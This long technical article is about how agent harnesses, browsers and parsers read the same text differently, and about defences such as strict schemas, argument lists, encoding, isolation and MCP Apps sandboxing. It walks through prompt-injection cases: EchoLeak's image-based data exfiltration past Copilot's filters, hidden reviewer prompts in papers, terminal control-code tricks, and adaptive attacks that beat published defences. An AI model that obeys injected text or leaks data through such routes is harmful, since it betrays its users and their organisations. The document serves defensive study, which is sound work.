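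The method also works only in browsers. Hong, a developer, complained on social media that JavaScript programs on servers, where much of the cleaning happens, still depend on libraries with their own HTML parsers. If an agent's chat window displays HTML, the browser that displays it should therefore do the final cleaning, even if the server has already cleaned it.

Agent tools can follow the same design. A payment tool could offer a preview that parses the request, stores the refund it would make, and returns the details with a reference number. The harness checks those details and confirms by sending only the number, so the tool never reads the amount a second time. This works only with a trusted tool, because a malicious one could describe one refund and make another.

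### Calls that fit a schema

Someone who builds an agent can often stop the model from writing a malformed call, whereas browser makers could not control what millions of websites sent them.

A language model writes one token at a time. It gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software that runs it picks one. In schema-constrained generation, that software first rules out every token that would break the tool's schema. Suppose a region field may contain only "eu" or "us", and the model gives "eu" a probability of 50%, "us" 30% and "Europe" 20%. The software removes "Europe" and divides the other two probabilities by their total of 80%, so "eu" gets 62.5% and "us" gets 37.5%. OpenAI and other model providers offer this as a strict mode for tool calls.

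A schema constraint guarantees that a call has the right form, but not that its values are correct. The model can still pick "us" for a customer in France, and a field that accepts any text can hold a shell command or a web page. A narrow schema is therefore safer than a loose one. For example, an "amount" field could accept only a whole number of pence up to a maximum, instead of any text.

The form of a call isn't fully guaranteed either. The call may stop halfway if the model reaches its length limit. Providers also support different parts of the schema language, and a builder may not know whether their provider rules out repeated names.

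For these reasons the harness still needs a strict parser. It should reject invalid JSON, repeated names, wrong types, and any text after the end of the call. It should also reject fields that are not in the schema, because a permission check may ignore an unknown field that the tool behind it still accepts as an old option.

### Commands as lists

Permission checks in several coding agents have read commands differently from the shell that ran them. The vendors' fixes mostly reduce how much of the shell's behavior the check has to account for.

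Anthropic changed how Claude Code decides which commands may run without approval, replacing a list of forbidden patterns with a list of permitted ones. Claude Code now prompts the user when the check cannot interpret a command. Google changed Gemini CLI so that approval for one program no longer covers other programs on the same line.

OpenAI's Codex splits a line into separate commands only if the line uses a few simple shell features, and then applies its rules to each command. It treats any more complicated line as a single command without trying to interpret it, so a rule that permits one part does not permit the rest. The user gets some extra approval requests as a result, but Codex does not need a perfect copy of the shell's parser.

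A harness can avoid the shell for many tasks. Most programming languages can start a program from a list that holds its name and each argument as separate items, and Python's standard library does this by default. The operating system passes the items on directly, so punctuation that a shell would treat as an instruction stays part of the argument. The permission check examines the same list that the operating system receives.

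Argument lists still have limits. The program being started may interpret its arguments in unexpected ways, and some programs exist to run other programs. On Windows, the list becomes a single line of text again before the new program splits it, and starting a batch file may still involve the system shell. Developers also like the shell because it can combine programs in one line. A coding agent can have separate tools for frequent jobs, such as running tests or searching files, and ask for approval when it needs the shell.

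### Repairing malformed calls

Many harnesses repair a malformed tool call before they parse it. Libraries such as json_repair for Python add missing quotation marks and brackets. Vercel's AI SDK, a toolkit for building applications around models, lets a developer supply a function that tries to fix a failed call, for example by asking a model to write the arguments again. LangChain, another toolkit, puts calls it cannot parse into a separate list, and the developer decides what to do with them.

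Repair is useful. A model that has written a long file into a tool call may have misplaced one comma, and writing the whole call again takes time and money. Smaller models make such mistakes more often, and the software that runs them may not support schema constraints. Chat windows also have to parse unfinished JSON to show an answer while the model is still writing it.

Repairing malformed output is much like content sniffing, because in both cases a program receives something that breaks the rules and guesses what the producer meant. Two repair libraries can guess differently, as Internet Explorer and Safari did. Repair also hides the fault from whoever could correct it. A site owner who tested only in Internet Explorer never learned that the server's labels were wrong. Similarly, a model trained in a harness that silently repairs its calls may never learn to write them properly.

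But browsers guessed because a site's owner might take years to fix a label, or never fix it. Agents need repair less than browsers needed guessing, because a model can try again within seconds. The effects of a repair are also easier to contain, because the builder of a harness controls most of what happens after it, whereas browser makers had no control over the filters on other people's websites.

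Most importantly, the harness should repair the model's output before checking it. If the permission check runs on the original text but the tool receives the repaired version, any repair could give the tool a different instruction from the one that was checked. The harness should also repair only faults that have one plausible correction.

| Fault | Possible repair | Better response |
|---|---|---|
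| Extra comma after the last field | Remove it | Repair, then check |
| Missing bracket between nested objects | Add one at the end | Ask again, because a field could belong to either object |
| Repeated name | Keep one of the values | Ask again |
| Text that stops halfway | Add the closing quotation mark | Ask again |
| Prose that resembles a tool call | Run it as a call | Leave it as prose |

Text that stops halfway is the most dangerous of these. Suppose the model is writing a call to delete one subfolder and reaches its length limit just after the name of the parent folder. The repaired call is valid and deletes everything in the parent folder. The check may approve it if the agent has permission to delete things there.

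Browsers could safely guess what type of content they had received as long as the guess never gave the content more authority than its label allowed. A system that runs prose as a tool call breaks this rule. If it instead mistakes a call for prose, the only result is that an action isn't taken, and the user can ask for it again.

A harness that repairs outputs should count the repairs. If the count rises suddenly after a model update, the builder will know that something has changed, which silent repairs would have hidden.

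### Should a receiver be tolerant?

Engineers have argued about this since long before AI agents existed. In his January 1980 specification of the Internet Protocol, Jon Postel advised that programs be "conservative" in what they send and "liberal" in what they receive. Later engineers made this a general rule and named it the robustness principle. Thomson and Schinazi (2023) point out in *Maintaining Robust Protocols* that Postel, in the sentence just before this advice, concedes that people might interpret the specification differently, so he was giving advice for working with imperfect specifications.

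The argument for tolerating unexpected input is that it keeps programs compatible. No specification is complete, and engineers learn what is missing only after people start using it. If every early program had rejected all unexpected input, the first networks might have connected very little. Thomson and Schinazi accept this and agree that software should survive faults and attacks, but they object to accepting unexpected input silently and permanently.

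A protocol can decay when one program sends something slightly wrong and others accept it. The error spreads because the program's author never hears about it, and eventually every new program has to accept it too. In TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, some widely used servers dropped the connection if a client's opening message ended with an empty extension. The fault was in the servers, but the makers of clients had to rearrange their messages to avoid it.

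According to Thomson and Schinazi, a protocol tends to settle in one of two stable states. In one, most existing programs are strict, so a faulty new program fails at once and its author fixes it. In the other, most are tolerant, so a faulty new program works and the next program has to tolerate its faults. Browsers reached the tolerant state with MIME types, so the first browser to stop guessing a file's type would have lost users.

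Security researchers who call their approach language-theoretic security, or LangSec, object to Postel's advice on different grounds. Len Sassaman, Meredith Patterson and Sergey Bratus proposed replacing it with a rule to be definite about what a program accepts. Under this rule, a designer defines the valid inputs with a formal grammar, and the program checks that the whole input matches the grammar before acting on any part of it.

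LangSec also has a mathematical argument for simple formats. For the simplest grammars, such as those that regular expressions describe, a program can always determine whether two grammars accept the same inputs. No program can do this for every pair of context-free grammars, a larger class that allows unlimited nesting. So with a complicated format, there may be no general way to prove that the checker and the acting reader agree.

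HTML is the best counterexample to strictness. Many popular sites still contain invalid HTML, so a browser that refused it would be useless. Thomson and Schinazi allow for this because flexibility helps the ordinary people who write HTML. The flexibility is workable because the HTML standard now defines how to parse invalid pages, so every browser should build the same tree from the same mistakes. BGP, the protocol that networks use to exchange routing information, developed in a similar way. It originally required resetting the whole session after an invalid message, but many operators ignored that rule. A later standard adopted their milder responses and specified exactly when each one applies.

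Readers can therefore be tolerant and still agree on a single reading if they all tolerate the same things in the same way. The remaining dispute is mostly about which software can still be changed. Thomson and Schinazi limit their advice to software that people can update promptly. The Internet Architecture Board, which published the advice, gave it "broad but not unanimous approval" because some engineers doubted how widely it applied.

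The case for strictness is strong between a model and its own harness, because the builder can update the harness in a day and can send the model an error that describes exactly what was wrong. Strictness is harder with other people's MCP servers, because a client that rejects a popular server may lose users to one that accepts it. The builder can instead tolerate a specific fault for a limited time, document how the client handles it, and report it to the server's developers. The choice matters most while the protocol is young, because later servers will copy whatever the early clients accept.

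## Preparing output for each destination and limiting the damage of a wrong reading

A builder who labels every part of an agent's output and parses it strictly will still miss something, such as a reader that nobody listed. OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance, assumes this in its 2026 list of the ten main risks for language model applications. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) quotes OWASP's advice to "stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled" and to design the rest of the system so that nothing important breaks when the model is fooled.

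Builders can encode text, which means rewriting it so that its destination displays or stores it instead of treating it as instructions. They can also isolate a reader so that it can't do much harm if it misreads the output.

### One product name, several encodings

Suppose the shop sells a product called `Tom's Nuts & Bolts <XL>`, and its support agent mentions the product in a reply. If the name is put into a web page unchanged, the browser treats `<XL>` as an unknown HTML tag, and the customer never sees the size. If it is put unchanged into an SQL database query, where an apostrophe marks the end of text, the database would end the text after "Tom", read the rest as part of the command, and report an error.

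| Destination | Prepared text | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| HTML | `Tom's Nuts &amp; Bolts &lt;XL&gt;` | Codes replace the ampersand and angle brackets, and the browser displays the original characters |
| Markdown | `Tom's Nuts & Bolts \<XL\>` | A backslash makes each bracket ordinary text |
| SQL | `'Tom''s Nuts & Bolts <XL>'` | Quotation marks enclose the name, and a second apostrophe shows that the text continues |

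This name contains no control codes, so a terminal can print it unchanged. A log with one record per line can also store it unchanged. But if the model had put a line break in the name, the log would appear to contain two records, and the model would have written all of the second. Writing each record as JSON prevents this, because JSON represents a line break inside a value as a two-character code.

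No single encoding suits every destination. A terminal that receives the HTML version prints the HTML codes, and a web page that receives the SQL version shows two apostrophes. The harness should therefore store the original text and encode it for each destination only when sending it there. If it encodes the text earlier, another program may encode it again, and the customer will see `&amp;` in the product's name.

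For SQL, parameterised queries are better than encoding. The program sends the database a command with a placeholder and sends the value separately. The database never interprets the value as a command, so no character in it needs special treatment. OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* recommends both parameterised queries and encoding suited to each destination. It also advises developers to treat the model like any other user and check what it sends.

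A parameterised query protects only the values. If an agent writes the whole query, the command itself comes from the model. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre advises against running such queries directly. A builder who needs them for a reporting tool can at least connect through a database account with read-only access to a few tables.

Encoding also removes formatting. If the chat window has to show the model's bold text and links, the builder needs a sanitizer that keeps some markup and drops the rest, with the parsing problems that involves.

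OWASP calls the underlying fault "improper output handling", which Respan (2026) summarises as too little checking and cleaning of a model's output before another component uses it. The edition of the list that OWASP (2026) published in August ranks it tenth, down from fifth, but defines it more broadly. According to Invicti, the entry now covers terminals and code editors that act on control codes, and programs that automatically fetch outside content named in a model's output.

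The fall in rank is weak evidence that the problem has become less serious. Three quarters of each risk's score comes from a community vote, and the rest comes from a collection of reported incidents. Invicti attributes the fall to the growing urgency of the other nine risks.

### Terminals that obeyed control codes

A terminal obeys the control codes in the text it receives, and can't tell whether a program or a language model wrote them.

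In 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger tested what happens when command-line tools print a model's output without encoding these codes. Embrace The Red's *Terminal DiLLMa* lists effects including changing the window's title, moving the cursor, clearing the screen and hiding part of the response. Someone who could influence the model, for example through a web page it read, could therefore affect what its user saw.

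Removing control codes from terminal output matters most when the user is deciding whether to approve an action. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, failed to do this in its approval prompts. According to GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Escape, Meta, or Control Sequences*, tools could include control codes in their descriptions, and OpenClaw passed the codes on to the terminal. A malicious tool could therefore falsify the text the user relied on to decide. The flaw affected versions from 2026.2.13 until 2026.3.25, which fixed it.

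The remedy is to turn control codes into visible characters before printing them. Tracing-subscriber, a logging library for Rust, has done this since version 0.3.20. In earlier versions, according to GCVE, a log entry could alter the screen of anyone who viewed the log in a terminal. The library now escapes the codes whenever its output might end up on a terminal, because it can't detect how people will view the log later.

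A harness should do the same to everything its own developers did not write, including tool names, file names and error messages. It can keep line breaks and tabs. If the product uses colour, the harness should add the colour codes after filtering. Otherwise the filter will disable them, and a developer who wants the colours back may remove the filter.

### Why uploads get a separate domain

Encoding doesn't help when the destination is supposed to run the content, or when a reader misinterprets the content despite precautions. The damage then depends on what that reader can access.

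Websites have limited this damage for years by serving uploads from a separate domain. Suppose a photo site keeps its accounts at photos.example and its uploads at photo-files.example. If a browser wrongly treats an upload as a web page and runs a script in it, the script runs under the origin photo-files.example. The browser blocks it from reading the user's account pages because they belong to a different origin. The filter and the browser still treat the file differently, but the attacker gains little from it.

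A separate domain for uploads doesn't protect the main domain if the main domain serves the same files. Google's upload domain failed to stop the GIFAR attack because the same pictures were also available at a google.com address. A subdomain such as files.photos.example gives weaker protection than a separate domain. It counts as a different origin, but cookies, the small pieces of data that keep a user logged in, can apply to a domain and all its subdomains.

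Uploads on one domain also share an origin, so a malicious file may be able to read another user's files. A site that stores private files can give each user a separate subdomain of the upload domain. It then needs another way to control access, because the upload domain doesn't receive the login cookie. One common solution is a long, unguessable address that expires after a few minutes.

### How Chrome keeps data out of the wrong process

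A page's origin limits what its scripts may read, but the page may embed images and scripts from any site without permission. A malicious page can use the URL of a bank's account data as the address of an image. The browser fetches the data with the user's login cookie, if the bank's cookie settings allow it, and then fails to display it as an image. For years this was harmless because the page could not read the data.

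Spectre, a family of attacks that became public in 2018, changed this by letting a page read the memory of the operating-system process it runs in. The browser had already loaded the bank's data into that process while trying to draw the picture, so the page could read the data.

Chrome's developers responded by running different sites in different processes and withholding data that a page had no reason to receive. Chromium's *Blocking Cross-Site Documents for Site Isolation*, an early version of the design, starts from the principle that these processes should not have access to data they don't need. *Intent to Implement and Ship* (Reis, April 2018) announced the resulting feature, Cross-Origin Read Blocking (CORB).

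CORB protects HTML, JSON and most XML, since a page has no legitimate use for another site's HTML as an image or a script. When Chrome blocks a response, it empties the body and removes the headers. Chromium's *Cross-Origin Read Blocking (CORB)* explains that this must happen before the response reaches the page's process, because a Spectre attack could read anything that gets there.

#### Sniffing to confirm a label

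Some servers label GIF images as HTML, so if Chrome had blocked every response labelled HTML, pictures would have disappeared from pages that had always worked. CORB therefore checks the first bytes of the response and blocks it only if they look like the labelled type. Chromium's *Cross-Origin Read Blocking for Web Developers* calls this "confirmation sniffing".

In 2007 Internet Explorer's guess about a file's type could override an image label and let the file run scripts. CORB also guesses, but it can only withhold a response from a page. A wrong guess means that either an image doesn't load or data reaches a process that shouldn't have it.

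When Chrome can't confirm the label, it lets the response through. Chromium therefore recommends that sites send the nosniff header with sensitive data, which makes Chrome block the response based on its label alone. So the header also protects data that nobody uploaded and that contains no script.

#### From forbidden types to permitted ones

CORB has the same weakness as Adobe's list of forbidden beginnings, because it covers only the types someone thought to include. Its successor, Opaque Resource Blocking (ORB), lists what pages may legitimately embed and blocks everything else. Chromium's *Cross-Origin Read Blocking / Opaque Resource Blocking (CORB/ORB)* describes the aim as having "positive evidence" that a response is of the intended type before the page's process receives it.

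Images have signatures that can supply this evidence, but JavaScript is ordinary text and has none. The full ORB proposal would parse a doubtful response as JavaScript and allow it only if parsing succeeded. Chromium decided not to parse whole responses and shipped a reduced version called "ORB v0.1". This version searches the first kilobyte for signs of HTML, XML or JSON, and for prefixes that some sites put before JSON to stop it from running as a script. It always blocks a few types, such as ZIP archives and CSV files. It allows any response it can't identify.

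The Chromium project acknowledges that the reduced version doesn't meet its own goal. It made this compromise to avoid breaking well-meaning sites, a concern that also slowed the earlier fixes to content sniffing.

Blocking can also leak a little information. The XS-Leaks Wiki's *Cross-Origin Read Blocking* warns that an attacker may be able to observe whether the browser blocked a response. If a site sends one kind of response to logged-in users and another to everyone else, the blocking could reveal whether the visitor has an account there. The wiki describes such leaks as less serious, in most cases, than what Spectre could expose.

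Agent builders can apply Chrome's principle more easily, because the harness controls what each reader receives. An agent that writes release notes doesn't need the production server's password, so the harness should leave it out of that agent's input. If the harness sends the password with a request to ignore it, or with an MCP annotation that clients don't have to follow, anyone who can influence the agent could obtain it.

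### Web pages from models and tools

Some chat products let a model write a small web page, such as a loan calculator, and run it beside the conversation. The product can't treat this page as text, because the page's script has to run. But if the page ran in the chat product's own origin, the script could read the user's other conversations. The product should therefore serve the page from a separate domain, as a photo site should with a stranger's upload, and put it in a sandboxed frame, a part of a web page that the browser runs with reduced permissions.

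MCP Apps, an MCP extension for pages that come from tools, lets a server supply an interactive interface, such as a seating plan. The host, which is the application the user sees, such as a chat program, displays the interface. Model Context Protocol (2025) presented the proposal in November 2025, and MCP.Directory's *MCP Apps Spec 2026* dates the ratified version to 26 January 2026.

The extension combines several of the web's protections:

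- **A dedicated type.** The page has an address that begins with ui:// and the MIME type `text/html;profile=mcp-app`. A host can therefore distinguish an interface from an HTML file that a tool has returned as data.
- **A mandatory sandbox.** The specification from Model Context Protocol requires hosts to run the page in a sandboxed frame. If the host is itself a web page, the frame must have a different origin from the host.
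- **Messages through the host.** The page communicates with the host in MCP's ordinary JSON format, so the host can log its requests and refuse them.
- **A content policy.** The server declares which outside addresses the page needs, and the browser blocks the others. If the server declares none, the page can't connect to anything outside.

The label has changed since the proposal, when it was `text/html+mcp` (MCPBundles, 2025). An ordinary browser doesn't recognise that label as HTML, so it would show the source code as plain text or download the file without running its script. Browsers ignore the "profile" part of the present label and treat the file as a normal web page. This makes no difference inside a host that follows the specification, but a developer who copies such a file to a website with its label gives the script that site's authority.

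The server also declares the pages in advance, separately from the data that will fill them, much as a database receives a parameterised command separately from its values. A host can therefore inspect a page before any tool runs.

The server writes the content policy's list of permitted addresses, so a malicious server can include its own address and collect whatever the user types into the page. The host may apply a tighter policy, and a cautious host would show the user which addresses a new server lists.

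A sandbox also doesn't prevent a person from misreading the page. A sandboxed frame can contain a convincing copy of the host's approval button or login form. The host should mark the frame's edges clearly and keep its real approval prompts outside the frame.

Hosts don't have to support the extension. Model Context Protocol's *@modelcontextprotocol/ext-apps* explains that tools return text to hosts that don't support it. One user may therefore see an interactive page while another sees text, and the server's developer has to keep the two consistent.

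### Pictures that carried data out

A chat window can leak data without running any script. To display a picture, a browser requests it from the server named in the picture's address. If a model writes that address and includes private data in it, the server's owner receives the data with the request.

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's email and documents, worked this way. An attacker sent an employee an email containing instructions for the model. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve the email along with genuine documents, follow the instructions, and put confidential data in an image address. The employee didn't have to click anything. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, described it as a variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products.

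Microsoft had several defences in place. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, an account from the team that discovered the flaw, explains how each one failed:

- A classifier searched incoming text for instructions to the model. It missed the email, which seemed to address a human reader.
- A filter removed outside links and images from Copilot's answers. Markdown has more than one way to write these, and the filter recognised fewer of them than the chat window did.
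- A content policy let the browser load images only from approved hosts. One approved host belonged to Microsoft Teams and would fetch outside addresses on request, so it passed the data on.

The second failure is an ordinary disagreement between readers. The third is harder to anticipate, because the browser enforced the policy correctly. A list of approved hosts offers little protection if one of them will contact any address it receives. Whoever writes the list has to consider what each host does with a request as well as who owns it.

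The discoverers reported the flaw in January 2025, and according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Microsoft finished the patch in May. SecurityWeek reported that the fix was on Microsoft's servers, so customers had nothing to install. Ravia adds that Microsoft confirmed the flaw had affected no customers.

Microsoft (2025) separates its defences that only make an attack less likely, such as classifiers, from those that rule it out. It prefers the second kind, and says it used this approach to block an image leak that Rehberger had reported. It took similar steps against certain untrusted links.

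A builder can get a comparable guarantee by never letting the chat window load an image from an address the model wrote. The harness parses the Markdown once, removes such images from the parsed result, and passes that result to the chat window. The window can still show charts and photographs that the harness has stored. Links need separate treatment because they can carry data in the same way, although only if the user clicks on them. Showing the full address helps attentive users, but protecting other users requires restricting where links may lead.

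### When the reader needs real power

Isolation works well for a photograph or a seating plan because neither needs access to anything valuable. A payment tool has to move money, so a sandbox that prevented this would make it useless. The builder can only limit how much power the tool has and for how long.

The shop's support agent, for example, can refund up to £100 at a time. If an attacker fools it 300 times in one night, the shop can lose £30,000 even though every refund was within the limit. A daily cap of £1,000 would limit the loss to £1,000, whichever reader made the mistake. The cap has to be in the payment system, because a model that has been fooled may not enforce it.

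Permissions can be narrower in other ways. A tool that searches email doesn't need permission to send it. A tool that tidies folders can move files to a recycle bin and leave permanent deletion to a person. "Excessive agency", OWASP's category for agents with more access or independence than they need, rose from sixth place to third in the 2026 list.

Even a narrow tool can leak information. Microsoft points out that if an attacker can observe whether an agent calls a tool, each observation can reveal the answer to one yes-or-no question, or one bit. Fourteen answers can distinguish 2¹⁴ = 16,384 possibilities, enough to identify a four-digit PIN. The only way to rule out this leak is to keep the PIN from the agent.

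Where a serious risk remains, Microsoft relies on the user's explicit consent. Copilot can draft an email in Outlook, but the user has to approve and send it. This makes the user the final check, so approval requests have to be rare enough that people read them.

Coding agents can work in isolation for longer than most other agents. A harness can run their commands in a container, a closed environment with its own files and no network connection, where a misread command destroys only temporary copies. But the code eventually has to run on the shop's real website, with access to its customers and database. OWASP's 2026 entry on output handling now includes insecure code written by AI assistants, which Respan describes as the same failure at a different point in the process. So reviewing a coding agent's work before release matters more than approving each command it runs inside the container.

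## When the reader is a language model

Another language model may review a coding agent's work before release or write the release notes. Unlike a shell or a JSON parser, a language model has no fixed grammar. No character or phrase reliably marks where information ends and instructions begin, so the model may treat any text it receives as an instruction.

Prompt injection is text in a model's input that the model follows as an instruction, although the developer meant it as data. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler et al., 2026) calls the attack direct when the user types the text, and indirect when the text arrives in something the model processes, such as a web page or an email. The EchoLeak attack on Copilot was indirect.

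A model's reading of the same text can also change. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, replayed 2,679 attacks that had each worked at least once. Many failed on the same model they had worked on before. The attacks succeeded 45% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time against the newer Gemini 3 Pro. A builder who changes the model therefore changes one of the readers, even if the harness stays the same.

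### Hidden text in scientific papers

The title of the 2009 browser study refers to papers that review themselves, which they did using a hidden script. In 2025, some authors tried to get the same result with instructions written in plain English.

In July 2025, Nikkei's *'Positive review only'* (2025) reported hidden instructions to AI reviewers in 17 preprints, which are papers that authors post before formal peer review. The lead authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries. Most of the papers were in computer science, according to The Japan Times, and the instructions were in white text or extremely small type. Lin (2025), in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*, searched again and found 18:

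- Ten told the model to write a positive review.
- Three told it to recommend accepting the paper.
- Two did both.
- Three gave it an outline, with strengths to praise and trivial weaknesses to mention.

The true number is probably higher, because an author could hide the text in the copy sent to reviewers and remove it before posting the paper publicly.

The trick worked because people and models receive different versions of a PDF. A person sees the rendered page, where white text on a white background is invisible. Software that prepares the file for a model often extracts the characters and ignores their colour and size.

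Lin cites an experiment in which injected text raised review scores from 5.34 to 7.99. But in Lin's own tests, hidden instructions made no difference when the user explicitly asked for critical comments. So whether a sentence in the paper works as an instruction depends partly on the user's request, which the paper's author never sees.

Some authors defended the hidden text as a way to catch reviewers who used AI against the rules. Lin doubts this because the instructions consistently favoured the author, when a harmless instruction, such as one to review a different paper, could have caught those reviewers too.

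#### What the conferences did

ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, responded in a 2025 statement (quoted in Willison, 2025) that hidden requests for a good review are scientific misconduct, even though it had forbidden its reviewers to write reviews with language models. It compared the requests to bribery, where an author who offers a bribe is also guilty, even if the reviewer is not allowed to take it. ICML did accept hidden text meant to detect AI-written reviews.

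The 2026 rules are broader. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* forbids "any attempts at prompt injection" by authors, and ICML lists the practice among the abuses that can lead to "cascading desk rejections". A desk rejection is a rejection without a full review.

ICML then used the technique itself. Each of its 2026 reviewers worked under one of two policies. One banned language models, and the other allowed them for understanding papers and polishing reviews. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) describes how the organisers added hidden text to every submitted PDF, instructing any model that read the file to include two particular phrases in the review. The organisers drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of picking any given pair was less than one in ten billion.

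The phrases turned up in 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, written by 506 people who had agreed not to use a language model. Someone checked each case by hand. ICML also rejected 497 papers because each paper's designated reviewer had broken the rule.

In tests shortly before the submission deadline, most models followed the hidden text more than 80% of the time, so text that no person could see was still reaching the models and changing what they wrote. They might have followed a harmful instruction less often, since a request to include two odd phrases gives a model little reason to refuse.

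NeurIPS, another large AI conference, bans reviewers from uploading papers to chatbots but lets them use chatbots for background research. It hid instructions for chatbots in its 2026 papers too, and a human reader saw some of them. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) describes how Sören Auer, a computer scientist, made some of the text visible by converting papers from PDF to Word. He initially rejected one paper because he thought its authors had planted the instructions. The organisers have been telling reviewers who notice the text not to penalise the paper.

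Journals' policies differ even more. Lin cites a survey of 100 leading medical journals in which 46% banned AI from peer review, 32% allowed limited use and 22% gave no guidance. Starting with its 2026 meeting, AAAI, also an AI conference, began giving every paper an AI-generated review alongside the human ones. The model is now an official reader, so AAAI's organisers have to deal with hidden text even if every reviewer follows the rules.

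#### Giving both readers the same page

Lin recommends that journals compare the text they extract from a PDF with the text that character-recognition software reads from a picture of the page. Any large difference suggests hidden text. A journal that runs its own AI reviewer could also give the model only the text from the picture. This is a form of re-encoding, though the software may still pick up letters too faint or small for a person to notice.

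Even then, the author can influence the model through the visible text. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) cites a study in which rewriting papers without changing their scientific content raised AI review scores by 0.45 points on average. Human reviewers also respond to good writing, but an author can't test hundreds of versions on them before submitting one, as they can with a model.

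### Invisible characters in source code

Text can also be invisible whatever its colour. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes characters with no visible shape. Some join several symbols into one emoji, and others control whether text runs left to right or right to left. In 2021, Nicholas Boucher and Ross Anderson of the University of Cambridge showed that direction controls could make source code appear to a human reviewer in a different order from the one read by the compiler, the program that translates the code for the machine.

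One group of invisible characters includes a counterpart for each letter of the English alphabet. An editor doesn't display sentences written in these characters, but a language model may understand them.

Editors and code-hosting sites mostly responded by exposing the characters. The editor Visual Studio Code highlights invisible characters and letters that closely resemble others. GitHub puts a warning on files that contain direction controls. Neither deletes the characters, because they have legitimate uses. Persian spelling, for instance, needs an invisible character to keep certain letters from joining.

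A harness can remove Unicode's invisible tag characters, except in the few flag emoji that use them, and replace other suspicious characters with visible codes. It should do this before the text reaches either the model or the user. If it cleans only the displayed text, the model still receives the hidden sentence and the reviewer is even less likely to find it.

### Re-encoding, strict formats and labels

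Re-encoding a photograph removes a hidden program because the program isn't part of the picture, but a prompt injection can survive rewording because it is part of the text's meaning. In an experiment by Peters-Gill and colleagues, a model summarised database records that contained a planted instruction, and the next agent still followed the instruction after reading the summary.

A strict format has a similar limit, because a field that accepts any text can hold an instruction. It works much better if no field can hold a sentence. Suppose the shop's support agent receives refund requests by email. A model without tools can read each email and fill in a form with an order number and one of five permitted reasons. The agent that handles refunds receives only the form. An attacker can still get a false reason onto the form, as any dishonest customer could, but can't send the refund agent a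 message. The harness must also check that the order belongs to the person who sent the email.

Labels are the least dependable of these remedies. A technique called spotlighting marks or encodes untrusted text so that the model can tell where it came from. This only makes the model more likely to treat the text as data, whereas a browser that implements nosniff correctly always applies it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested spotlighting on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and banking tasks with planted attacks. The standard attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, but attacks adapted to the defence succeeded more than 95% of the time.

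The roles in chat formats depend on the model's training in the same way. Specialists disagree about whether better training or a different kind of input could make models obey these labels reliably enough.

### Can a model keep instructions and data apart?

#### The case that it can

Some of the strongest reported results from training come from OpenAI researchers. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained a version of GPT-5-Mini to rank instructions by their source, with tool results at the bottom. Each training task has a simple high-priority instruction, such as keeping a PIN secret. A second model writes a lower-priority message to make the first model disobey, tests it and improves it. A short program grades the answer, so grading doesn't rely on another model's judgment.

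A model could get good grades on such tasks by refusing everything that mentions a PIN, so the researchers included harmless requests that looked forbidden. Without these requests, the model's average score on tests for unnecessary refusals fell from 95% to 83%.

They then paid 127 people to attack the models, with a bonus for success. The attackers could revise their attempts as often as they liked. They succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one, although they made more attempts per task against the trained model (52 on average, compared with 33). When a second copy of the trained model checked the answers, the success rate fell to 7.1%. These tasks were of the same types as the training tasks, so the improvement may be smaller on other types. But training also lowered how often the model's answers beat those of an older OpenAI model, from 71%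 to 66%.

*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) builds the distinction between instructions and data into the input instead. A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers before processing it. ASIDE pairs up the numbers for each data token and rotates each pair by 90 degrees, so (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3). The word "delete" in an email therefore reaches the model as different numbers from the same word in the user's request. The software around the model selects which tokens to rotate, so an attacker can't imitate an instruction by copying its punctuation.

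This reduced the average attack success rate across several small open-weight models from 14.7% to 4.9% on one set of indirect injections and from 45% to 36% on another. The models had not been trained to resist attacks, so the reduction came from the new input format. However, both were existing test sets, and attacks in the harder one still succeeded more than a third of the time.

#### The case that it cannot

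The best-known argument against separation comes from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. In December 2025, David C, its technical director for platforms research, warned developers in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* not to expect a fix like the parameterised query. A database keeps commands and values apart, but a language model only predicts the next token from all the tokens so far. Developers try to add the distinction through training and labels, but the underlying technology doesn't have it, so prompt injection may never be fully preventable.

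David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer permissions tricks into acting for them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but with a language model they can only reduce how often it is confused and how much damage that causes. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong tool for it.

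The evidence from attackers supports this. Nasr and colleagues, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported almost no successful attacks. Their software repeatedly proposed an attack, observed the result and used it to write a better one. More than 90% of attacks succeeded against most of the defences:

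- MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections, went from a 2% success rate against fixed attacks to 96%.
- StruQ, which trains a model to expect instructions and data in separate parts of its input, failed in every case the researchers tried.
- Three of the four filters that search for injections let more than 90% through, and the fourth let through 71%.

More than 500 people also took part in an online contest, and between them they beat every defence they faced.

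This doesn't settle the matter for newer training methods. The researchers note that in image recognition, training gave meaningful protection only when the attacks kept improving throughout. *IH-Challenge*, which appeared five months later, trains its model that way. But Guo and colleagues also trained an attacking model against the finished defender, and the attacker's success rate kept climbing.

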